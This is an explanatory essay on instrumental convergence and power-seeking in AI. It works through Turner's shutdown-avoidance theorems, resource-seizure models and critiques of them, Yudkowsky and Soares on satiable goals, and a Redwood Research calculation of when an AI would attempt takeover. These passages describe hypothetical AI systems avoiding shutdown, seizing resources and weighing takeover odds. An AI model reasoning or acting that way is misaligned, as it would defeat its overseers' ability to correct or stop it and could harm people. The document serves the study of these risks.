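# Optimizing systems in nature and society that do not accumulate resources without limit

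## What it means to pursue a goal without accumulating

Many systems in nature and society pursue a goal competently but eventually stop acquiring resources. A resource is anything useful for many goals, such as energy, money, staff, territory or computing power. These systems have drawn attention in artificial intelligence (AI) research because an influential argument concludes that a capable system with almost any goal will try to get more resources, with no obvious stopping point.

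Open-ended accumulation means acquiring resources with no level at which the system would stop if more were available. A cat that has eaten enough leaves food in its bowl. A plumber keeps a two-person firm for decades and turns customers away in busy months. A thermostat heats a house to 20 °C and switches the furnace off, without refilling the half-empty fuel tank. All three do their jobs, but each could use more resources: body fat would carry the cat through a week without food, a third plumber could cover for illness, and a full tank would make next winter's heating safer. So it is not obvious why they stop, or whether they would still stop if circumstances changed. A system that accumulates without limit can look just like the plumber from the outside while something holds it back.

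### Optimizing systems

The cat, the firm and the heated house all tend to end up in a narrow range of states and to return there after a disturbance. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this behavior to define an optimizing system as a physical system that moves from any of a broad set of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from the guess x = 1, calculates the slope of the function (x² − 2)² and shifts x slightly downhill, repeating these steps until the slope is almost zero. If someone changes x to 1.9 halfway through, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new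 orbit after a push.

Flint treats the whole arrangement as the system, such as the house, furnace and thermostat together, rather than looking for a part that does the optimizing. The definition does not require growth. A tree qualifies because it regrows even after someone cuts it at the base. Its target is a tree of maximum size, which depends partly on the physics of moving sugar along the trunk. A person working to make money also qualifies, though Flint remarks in passing that this target has no upper bound, only a gradient of ever larger bank balances. Flint also asks whether a tiny change can point a system at a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because altering a few memory registers gives it a new destination. Retargeting a tree would require altering the genes in all of its cells.

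Most of the natural, social and artificial systems that researchers have studied for restraint meet the definition, but not all of them plan, that is, choose actions by predicting their results. A simple thermostat only reacts to the current temperature. A plant that trades sugar for nutrients with soil microbes recovers from damage much as Flint's tree does, without predicting anything. Animals plan to differing degrees. Firms and public agencies plan because the people who run them do, and they replace lost workers to get back to where they were. An AI agent that runs on a language model also plans, and it counts as an optimizing system for as long as it works on a task and recovers from setbacks. On Flint's account, a neural network that only picks out faces in images does not count. Populations that evolve restrained feeding may not meet the definition either. Natural selection may bring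 a population to some rate of consumption, but one has to check whether the population returns to that rate after a disturbance, and the process involves no planning.

This is a working definition, as the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), acknowledges this on its page *Defining optimization*. It also treats agents as a special kind of optimization process, since a ball rolling into a valley is not "trying" to get there. A reviewer of Flint's essay similarly objected that an agent also learns, and can therefore steer toward its goal in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. If one leaves learning out, the reviewer argued, infectious bacteria and runaway global warming fall into the same class as AI, although they call for very different remedies. That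 seems a fair warning about evidence from simple systems. A tree that stops growing shows that optimization does not entail endless growth, but it is weak evidence about a system that could work out how to get around such limits.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources, namely space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the paper's central sentence on this drive in its entry *Instrumental convergence*: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

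*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, uses a chess-playing robot to argue that pursuing a goal can lead a system to acquire resources. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal in chess. It needs hardware and energy to compute its moves, so it would play better with more of both. Money would also help. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later restatement of the argument, mentions chess books and chess tutors. Unless the goal includes some concern for other people, it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these things. The reasoning does not depend on the goal being chess, so it applies to other goals as well.

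The philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's argument that acquiring resources is one of these aims depends on expansion taking little effort. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any use, including backup systems and defenses. Once it could build a self-copying space probe, one successful launch would gain it a growing region of the universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if each extra resource added little. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to compute better plans for that planet. Bostrom extends the argument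 even to goals that look easy to satisfy, such as making 32 paperclips.

Bostrom attached conditions that later retellings often omit. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile to pursue more, and one that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may have nowhere to expand. Bostrom also observes that people usually acquire far more than their biological needs require, and attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence.

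According to Arbital, an agent would use every joule within reach if, for every plan it could adopt, there were another plan that used one more joule and had a higher expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, averaged by their probabilities). No plan that left energy unused could then be the best one. This condition fails for some agents. Arbital gives the exception of an agent whose goal takes a bounded effort in a bounded region, and which also prefers to have less impact on the world. Such an agent would take only the minimum that its task needs.

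A resource can be useful for a goal without being worth acquiring. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco when a $400 one will also get you there. To predict that an agent will acquire more resources, one has to show that no plan without further acquisition does better. Such a plan is hard to think of for a powerful agent that is trying to make as many paperclips as possible, but easy for a plumber. Arbital also presents the thesis as a claim about most possible goals, so examples of agents that stop acquiring resources do not refute it, however many there are. A large and varied collection of such agents could show which goals evolution, markets and training tend to produce, but that is a separate question from what most possible goals would imply.

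### Limited wants

A satiable goal is one that a system can meet fully, or nearly so, with limited resources. For example, once a system has proved a particular theorem, more paper adds nothing to the proof. A set point is the level of some quantity that a system works to restore from above as well as from below, as a thermostat does when it controls both a furnace and an air conditioner. A set point is stricter because the system works to get rid of a surplus, which is harmless to a system with a satiable goal.

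Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) gives the example of searching for a chess move that will win at least a pawn. The search can end with the first such move, even if a better one exists. A satisficer may still want a lot, because the standard for "good enough" may be very high or may rise after each success. An option that takes many resources can also meet the standard as easily as a modest one.

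### Four explanations for stopping

Simon wanted to explain how a mind with many needs keeps any one of them from taking over. His 1967 paper lists four events that can end work on a goal: success, a good-enough result, running out of time, and the failure of the methods tried. That list suits a single mind, but systems that live among others and must give something up for what they take need a slightly different one. Let v be what the next unit of a resource is worth to a system, given its goal, and let c be the value of what the system gives up to get that unit, including effort and risk. A system that weighs the two stops when v no longer exceeds c.

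A system may stop because it has met its goal, as when the cat is full and v has dropped to zero. In Simon's account, hunger grows with the hours since the last meal and interrupts other activity once it passes a threshold. This mechanism has to suit both how much food the animal can store and how long it needs to find more. After the meal, the cat turns to another need. Satiation is an internal limit, meaning that the reason to stop lies in the system's own goal or design and remains even when more is available.

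A system may also stop because the next unit costs more than it is worth. A third plumber would bring in money but would also add payroll, supervision and a greater risk in a slow year, so c exceeds v while v is still positive. This is an external limit, a reason to stop that comes from scarcity, cost, rivals, partners or rules.

Others may enforce the limit. A neighbor may defend the adjoining territory, or a licensing rule may cap the number of staff. A partner may impose a sanction by supplying less to another partner that contributes too little. These limits are also external, and they can restrain a system that would otherwise keep taking more resources.

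Finally, the system may be unable to represent or reach further resources. The thermostat has a temperature sensor and a furnace switch, but nothing that connects it to fuel deliveries. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) uses this point against Omohundro's chess example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves that people defined for it, so a strategy outside those moves is impossible by definition. The objection holds for an ordinary chess engine but not for Omohundro's robot, which is assumed to act in the world and be able to model the effects of its actions. As Arbital points out, a program will not treat computing power as useful unless it understands that having more helps it achieve more, or training happens to reinforce that behavior. Incapacity counts as an internal limit because it lies in the design and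 a bigger supply does not remove it. But an upgrade might remove it, so incapacity offers less assurance than a satiated goal.

### Why the outside limit has to be lifted

An observer can't tell from behavior alone why an owner doesn't hire. Suppose a third plumber would bring in $70,000 a year and cost $75,000, including the owner's extra trouble. An owner who wants more money would not hire. Neither would an owner who already earns enough, one whose license allows only two workers, or one who has never thought of hiring.

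Simon (1978) found the same difficulty in economics. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, reviewed facts that economists had cited as evidence that people and firms maximize. Demand curves generally slope downward, for example, but a higher price reduces how much buyers can afford, and that alone lowers demand under many different rules of choice. Executives' pay rises with the logarithm of company size. Profit maximization can explain this with special assumptions about managerial ability, but a customary ratio between a manager's pay and that of immediate subordinates explains it more simply. Simon concluded that no known aggregate data required a theory of maximizing rather than one of limited rationality.

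Changing the circumstances is more informative. If a government offers the plumber $20,000 a year toward a third worker's wage, the owner who wanted more money hires, and the contented owner does not. The owner with the restrictive license stays at two workers until someone removes that rule, and the owner who never thought of hiring has to hear about the offer first. So a test has to remove the limit that is actually stopping growth. If a system still stops growing after one outside limit is removed, that is evidence of an internal limit only to the extent that no other outside limit is now stopping it.

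A system can start acquiring again even if its goal is satiable. As c falls toward zero, such a system takes more until v also reaches zero, and then it stops. The plumber, for example, might settle at five staff. Distinguishing this from open-ended accumulation requires a large change in circumstances and enough time to see whether the system stops.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to this test. A researcher can make food freely available or remove a competitor while holding most other things fixed, though usually for a short time and in unusual surroundings. Field data on firms and agencies cover decades and real stakes, but an outside limit seldom lifts without other things changing too, as after a windfall or a change in the law. Surveys can reveal reasons that behavior doesn't show. Simon recommended observing decisions directly instead of relying on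 aggregate figures, and asking owners why they stay small is a crude way to do this. However, an owner who tried to grow and failed may later report never having wanted to.

The theorems on power-seeking derive behavior from stated assumptions about an agent's goals. Power here means the agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state, across a range of possible goals. The theorems do not establish which goals a particular animal or trained model has. It is fairly clear why an engineered controller stops, because someone wrote the stopping rule. One working controller proves that a system can be both competent and restrained, at least for that task, but it does not show how common such systems are.

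Tests of AI agents measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. Testers can run the same model hundreds of times with and without a limit, which they can't do with a person. They still have to rule out inability, because a model that leaves spare computing power unused may not have noticed it.

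## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence informally, and other researchers have since tried to prove parts of it mathematically. The best-known theorems show that in certain environments, an agent with most goals does best by keeping its options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. They do not show that most goals lead to open-ended accumulation.

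### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, such as the positions on a game board. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine how likely each next state is. The agent always knows which state it is in.

A goal in this model is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The agent collects that number each time it visits the state. The model gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the agent the largest possible discounted total. V(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

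V(s) measures how well the agent can do at one goal. Power is how well it can do on average across many goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state, and E is the average over the chosen range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect where it is now. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

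Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and collects the same reward r at every step, so V(s) is r/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to r. Since r averages 1/2, shutdown has a power of 1/2. At the entrance to a room with two end states, the agent can go to whichever has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the entrance has a power of 2/3. A third end state would raise this to 3/4.

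### Counting the orderings

These figures depend on the chosen range of goals. If the only goal in the range is to reach the shutdown state, shutdown has more power than the room. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its values among the states. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these permutations support it as oppose it.

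In one example, an agent must either shut down or enter the room, where it can settle in end state A or end state B. It cares only about its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, so the states it passes through on the way make no difference. The three final states (shutdown, A and B) have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Shutdown | End state A | End state B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
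| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Enter the room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Enter the room |

Four of the six orderings favor the room. The sizes of the rewards don't matter as long as they differ.

The general proof swaps rewards between outcomes. In any ordering where shutdown is best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room best. This swap never turns two different orderings into the same one, so at least as many orderings favor the room as favor shutdown. Exchanging shutdown with B instead gives two more orderings that favor the room, for a total of four against shutdown's two. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many permutations of the rewards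 favor the larger set. If the room had 500 end states, the orderings favoring it would outnumber those favoring shutdown by at least 500 to 1.

The theorems require a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of futures must contain a copy of the smaller one after some relabeling of states. For agents that discount the future, the copy has to match step by step, which is true in few environments. For agents that care only about long-run average reward, only the places where they can end up have to match, which is much more common. In the video game Pac-Man, contact with a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible end points. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it gains nothing from having more options later.

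Even a far-sighted agent may do better with less power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two routes. The first leads to a state from which the agent can reach three end states (power 3/4), and the second leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them (power 2/3). When rewards are random, the second route is better two-thirds of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour unless the third end state has the highest reward.

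### Agents that do not optimize

Real agents seldom find an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't require one. It requires the agent to be retargetable, meaning that whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, a certain permutation of those settings leads it to the larger set. Swapping rewards in the table redirects a maximizer in this way. The same swap works on an agent that always picks the worst outcome, one that is only more likely to pick better outcomes, and one that samples a few options and takes the best. More generally, it works on any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

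That list includes satisficers, which Turner and Tadepalli define as agents that pick at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3, so that outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both good enough. When shutdown is worth 0, both acceptable outcomes are in the room, so the satisficer always enters. In the other four orderings, one acceptable outcome is shutdown and the other is in the room, so it enters with a 50% chance. The satisficer is therefore more likely to enter than to shut down in two orderings, equally likely in four, and less likely in none, which is all the theorem requires.

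The result depends heavily on the random pick. A satisficer that shuts down whenever shutdown is good enough would do so in four of the six orderings, which reverses the result. The theorem does not apply to such an agent, because its choice depends on what the options are as well as on their utilities. The theorem also does not apply to Simon's chess player, who stops at the first good-enough move, because that choice depends on the order of the search. A satisficer therefore needs more than a threshold to reliably take few resources. For example, it could try options that use few resources first.

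The simplest agent that cannot be retargeted is one that makes the same choice whatever its reward function. An agent can also be impossible to retarget because it is incompetent. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever it is rewarded for. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword, in addition to the key in the first room. It would stay in the first room if keys were worth more and leave if swords were, so swapping the two values would retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli expect learning algorithms to become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful algorithm is one that people can direct at many tasks. The theorem is of little use for simple systems that are hard to retarget, such as Flint's tree or a thermostat, which can be set to a new temperature but not given a new kind of goal.

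### Agents after training

Developers train a system until it behaves well on the training data, rather than choosing its reward function at random. This might remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under some assumptions, training does not remove it.

Many reward functions assign the same rewards to every situation in the training data but differ elsewhere, for example in a new situation where the agent can shut down. If one of these functions favors shutdown there, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly produces another function that gives the same rewards on the training data but makes the agent avoid shutdown. This works because, in this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a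 reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, compared with 1 for a single visit. The discount factor has to be high enough for the repeated reward to be worth more than the single one.

This approach improves on counting all reward functions because it counts only goals that fit the training data. But training may make some of those goals much more likely than others, which a count does not reflect. A model that has complied with requests to stop in thousands of settings may well comply in the next one, and although the data do not guarantee this, the theorem does not show that it is unlikely.

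### Adding resources

None of these theorems treats resources as a separate quantity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, in one sentence of their discussion, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count ignores, and caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

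*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that does include resources. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates a pool of resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Each region gets a score at the end, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total score.

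The main question is whether the agent will leave alone a region it does not care about, such as one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it used. Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a plan leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch in the region the agent is indifferent to, adding the cheap lunch never lowers the plan's final score. If the new resources allow a better action elsewhere, the agent does strictly better by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents will tend to seize all available resources unless their utility function gives them a specific reason not to, and that these agents would trade with others only as long as trade gained them more than force.

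This conclusion has two limits. First, extra resources never do harm in the model, because storing, guarding and managing them takes no effort or money. Those burdens are a large part of why many animals and firms stop accumulating resources. Second, the lemma shows only that the agent does at least as well with the cheap lunch as without it. If the agent can already get the top score in every region it cares about, it does equally well whether or not it takes the resources, and the model does not predict which it will do. These ties may disappear when the agent is unsure that it has succeeded, as the next section discusses.

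### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow starts from the same ignorance about goals but reaches a weaker conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which acts it is more likely than chance to choose. The agent is biased toward acts that leave less to luck, acts that preserve its current desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

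Having more choices later is different from having more resources, though the two may coincide in a particular decision. Having more choices later can also conflict with leaving less to luck, because an act that opens up many later choices has less predictable results. In a reply to commenters, Gallow called it a difficult question which of these would outweigh the other in a given case.

Like Arbital, Gallow stresses that a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Bostrom's argument relies on expansion having only minor drawbacks for an advanced agent, but Gallow points out that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are minor already assumes something about its desires.

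The weak point is that Gallow samples desires so that how much an agent likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much it likes another, even a very similar one. Under most goals that people can describe, similar worlds have similar value. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will presumably value one with a million and one. This could matter a great deal for resources, which are most useful for goals that involve getting more and more of the same thing. Gallow has asked objectors which probability distribution they would use instead, which is a fair question because the literature has no agreed answer.

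Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis against the skeptical philosophers Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney's agents choose among positions that offer different sets of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The agents' utilities are random, with no outcome favored in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, every agent will choose it except one that is indifferent among all outcomes. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing and get about the same result as if it had died. Resources fit less well, because they would have to improve the agent's chances of achieving any goal whatever, which Tarsney calls quite an idealization.

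Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, predicts what random agents will tend to choose. The proof uses a case with four possible outcomes and two positions. The first position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, which likes every outcome but one, prefers the first position because it is certain to get an outcome it likes there, compared with a 5/6 chance in the second. A "hard to please" agent, which likes only one outcome, prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more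 common.

An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an AI agent had a good chance of getting it, the gaps in the ranking would hardly matter. Tarsney expects most such agents to be tempted unless they already have very good prospects or would have to make a very large sacrifice. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky. Nearly every animal and firm is in that situation, so their restraint leaves this exception almost untested.

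### From a count to a prediction

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments for catastrophe need a claim about how far agents would go to get resources. Resources might help with many goals, and many agents might pursue them, but few might do so far enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. The theorems do not show how much an agent would give up for power. Tarsney's framework goes a little further, in that an agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to widen its options in every direction. The size of that risk depends on the agent's utilities, which are unknown.

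Thorstad also disputes two arguments for the conjecture about resources. An agent may not need to take everything it can to keep its options open. Getting rid of people also removes whatever the agent could have done with them, and wanting to keep options is not the same as wanting as many as possible. The definition of power doesn't establish the conjecture either, since an agent can be well placed to achieve its goals and still want to save the whales. Tarsney similarly notes that power in this sense isn't always rivalrous. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to defer.

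Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless internal states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the earlier example, if Dreamland had three end states and the room had two, 72 of the 120 ways to order five rewards would favor Dreamland and 48 would favor the room. Adding more end states to Dreamland could raise its share of reward functions to almost any level.

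Thorstad sees two possible responses, both awkward. Someone who accepts the result has an easy solution to the shutdown problem, which is to build Dreamland. Someone who rejects it will presumably point out that the sheep-counting states are so similar that a sensible agent would value them equally. But then the number of states is not enough to show what an agent would choose, which also weakens the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown.

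A defender could count only differences that plausibly matter to a goal. The difference between a cured patient and a finished bridge would count, but not the one between two sheep counts, so the world outside would still offer more than Dreamland. This repair seems reasonable, but it requires knowing something about which goals are plausible, and the counting was supposed to work without that knowledge.

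Thorstad also argues that permutations have no bearing on motivation. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 10 will shut down. Other orderings would send it into the room, but that doesn't affect the agent unless it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the values this person places on the four acts favor a crime, yet nobody concludes that the person was lucky to turn out helpful. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making any crime more likely.

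The example is persuasive about people because their upbringing rules out most of those orderings. The dispute is about whether the training of AI systems is as dependable. Krakovna and Kramar show that the training data alone do not exclude the swapped goals, which is compatible with Thorstad's point that a goal that is not excluded can still be very unlikely. Thorstad offers some evidence that training works. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is a poor substitute for measurements of what AI agents do when they have real choices. Tarsney, who takes no position on how hard alignment will be, notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

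### What restrained systems can refute

Systems that limit their accumulation of resources cannot refute a claim about most possible goals, as Arbital's version of the thesis already implied. In the example above, two of the six orderings favor shutdown, so an agent that shuts down is consistent with the theorems. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor each one. By the same reasoning, a company that hoards cash does not confirm the theorems.

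Restrained systems provide evidence about whether real goals resemble a random draw. Suppose ten independently built agents each face the choice in the table. If their rewards were random, the chance that all ten would shut down is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. Ten shutdowns would therefore be strong evidence that the process that made these agents produces some goals more often than others. The count of four in six would still be correct, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how agents made by that process behave.

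The calculation is worthless if someone picked the ten agents because they shut down, and a collection of restrained systems has the same problem because its members were chosen for their restraint. A rate is more useful, such as the share of all small firms that stop growing when they could afford to expand. The cases are also not independent. Thousands of species share ancestors and face similar pressures, so they count as far fewer than thousands of separate draws. Finally, a bias in the goals that evolution or markets produce may not carry over to machine learning.

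A system can protect its options without accumulating more and more resources. The cat avoids death and the plumber avoids bankruptcy, and both behaviors count as seeking power in the sense of Turner and colleagues because they keep many futures available. Yet the cat stops eating and the plumber doesn't hire. The conjecture covers only optimal agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and neither the cat nor the plumber is one. The most relevant evidence would come from systems that plan far ahead, can take on many different goals, and have resources that are easy to get. If most of these systems still stopped accumulating, the conjecture would look doubtful as a prediction about real agents, even if someone later proved it for optimal ones.

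## Whether a goal that can be satisfied limits what an agent takes

An agent gains nothing from further resources once it has fully met its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, think a goal that can be met probably wouldn't stop a powerful AI from taking more. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that one of the AI's many wants could have no limit, that it might never be certain of success, and that it might want to defend its achievements forever. These arguments work well if taking more resources has no drawbacks for the agent. Otherwise, the amount it takes depends on how large the drawbacks are and how much the resources help.

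### One insatiable want among many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a goal that can be satisfied doesn't limit how much an agent takes overall if the agent also has a goal without a limit. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't keep stockpiling canisters. The same person's wish for wealth, or for a better world, is much harder to satisfy. An AI might meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but a single remaining goal could still give it a use for the rest of the universe.

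An agent with more wants is more likely to have an insatiable one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines that training gives an AI a utility function with a hundred pieces, and expects that at least one piece would always gain a little from one more erg (a tiny unit of energy). If each piece had an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 63%. At 5% each, it would be over 99%.

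An insatiable want changes what an agent does only if the agent gains more than it loses by pursuing it. Suppose an agent has met all its other wants, and the last one adds 0.001 to its utility for every unit of resources it acquires, without limit. If acquiring each unit also lowers its utility by 0.01, the agent takes nothing, and it looks just like an agent that is fully satisfied. If that loss falls to 0.0005, it takes everything within reach, although its goals are the same as before.

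The change is less abrupt if the agent values each additional unit less than the last. If an agent with R units values the next one at 1/R, it stops at 100 units when each costs 0.01, and at a million when each costs 0.000001. It would always like more, but any positive cost per unit eventually stops it.

Yudkowsky uses this point against examples of unambitious people. A friend who seems content with a small life has never had the chance to take over the universe, so the friend's behavior reveals little about what they would do with it. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, describes asking such people whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. A yes reveals a want that the difficulty of the task had hidden. But wiping out malaria can be finished, so the answer is not evidence of an insatiable want.

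An agent's other wants can also deter it from taking more, if trying puts their satisfaction at risk. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research (2026) considers an AI whose preferences are 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once its developers satisfy the first kind, the ambitious preferences may direct most of its behavior. Suppose the AI values its situation at 0.9 when its cheaply satisfied preferences are met, a successful takeover would raise that to 1, and a failed attempt would reduce it to 0. The AI would then attempt a takeover only if its probability of success were above 90%. An AI with only the ambitious preferences would try at any probability above zero. The deterrent disappears if the AI can take over without risk.

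Even a very weak preference can limit what an agent takes if it directly opposes acquisition. Yudkowsky notes that Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up only that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth in sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but won't pay without a reason. By the same arithmetic, a faint preference for keeping Earth alive would be reason enough to leave it in sunlight, as long as the AI values each unit of energy about equally.

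An agent with complicated goals could have such a preference as well as an insatiable want. Yudkowsky thinks the preference is unlikely to arise by chance. If Arnault gave $77 to one random thing after another, he would run out of money before three billion gifts, and there are far more possible things than that. This reply is fair if goals are close to random, but less convincing if training on human writing and human approval makes some concern for people much more likely than other preferences. Thorstad disagrees with the counting theorems on the same point.

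Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many people care about them and try to protect them. People also want land and wood, and they destroy the chimpanzees' habitat to get them. This is a good reason not to rely on weak concern when the resource is valuable to whoever takes it. It is weaker evidence about a single agent that could spare the habitat and give up almost nothing, because the people who clear forests are mostly not the ones who want to save chimpanzees.

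### Doubt about whether the goal is met

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, so it may keep spending resources on the first car. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red, since it could always spend more energy making sure the car was red. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the argument with an agent whose goal is only ten paperclips.

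How much such an agent takes is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The agent spends R units of resources on checks and repairs, which leave a failure chance of e^(−R), and each unit costs it c. The plan is then worth

1 − e^(−R) − cR

Additional resources lower the failure chance at a rate of e^(−R) per unit. The agent should keep acquiring resources until this rate falls to c, at R = ln(1/c). If the failure chance is instead 1/(1 + R), it falls more slowly, and the best stopping point is R = 1/√c − 1.

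| Cost per unit (c) | Best R if failure chance is e^(−R) | Best R if failure chance is 1/(1 + R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| 0 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The goal is the same throughout the table, but when resources become 10,000 times cheaper, the agent takes three times as much in the middle column and 111 times as much in the right-hand one. In the middle column, each check catches the same share of the errors that earlier checks missed. Returns fall off faster if the checks share a weakness. For example, if every check relies on the same camera, more checks don't reduce the chance that the camera is faulty, so the agent has no reason to run them to address that doubt.

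Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion corresponds to the bottom row. An agent with only one goal need not be in that row, even if it doesn't care about money or effort for their own sake, because acquiring resources can also endanger the goal. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, suggests that an AI with a modest target might not try to take over the world, because it could provoke opposition and be defeated. If each extra unit carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the result, c is about 0.000001 even if the energy is free, and the agent in the middle column stops at about 13.8 units.

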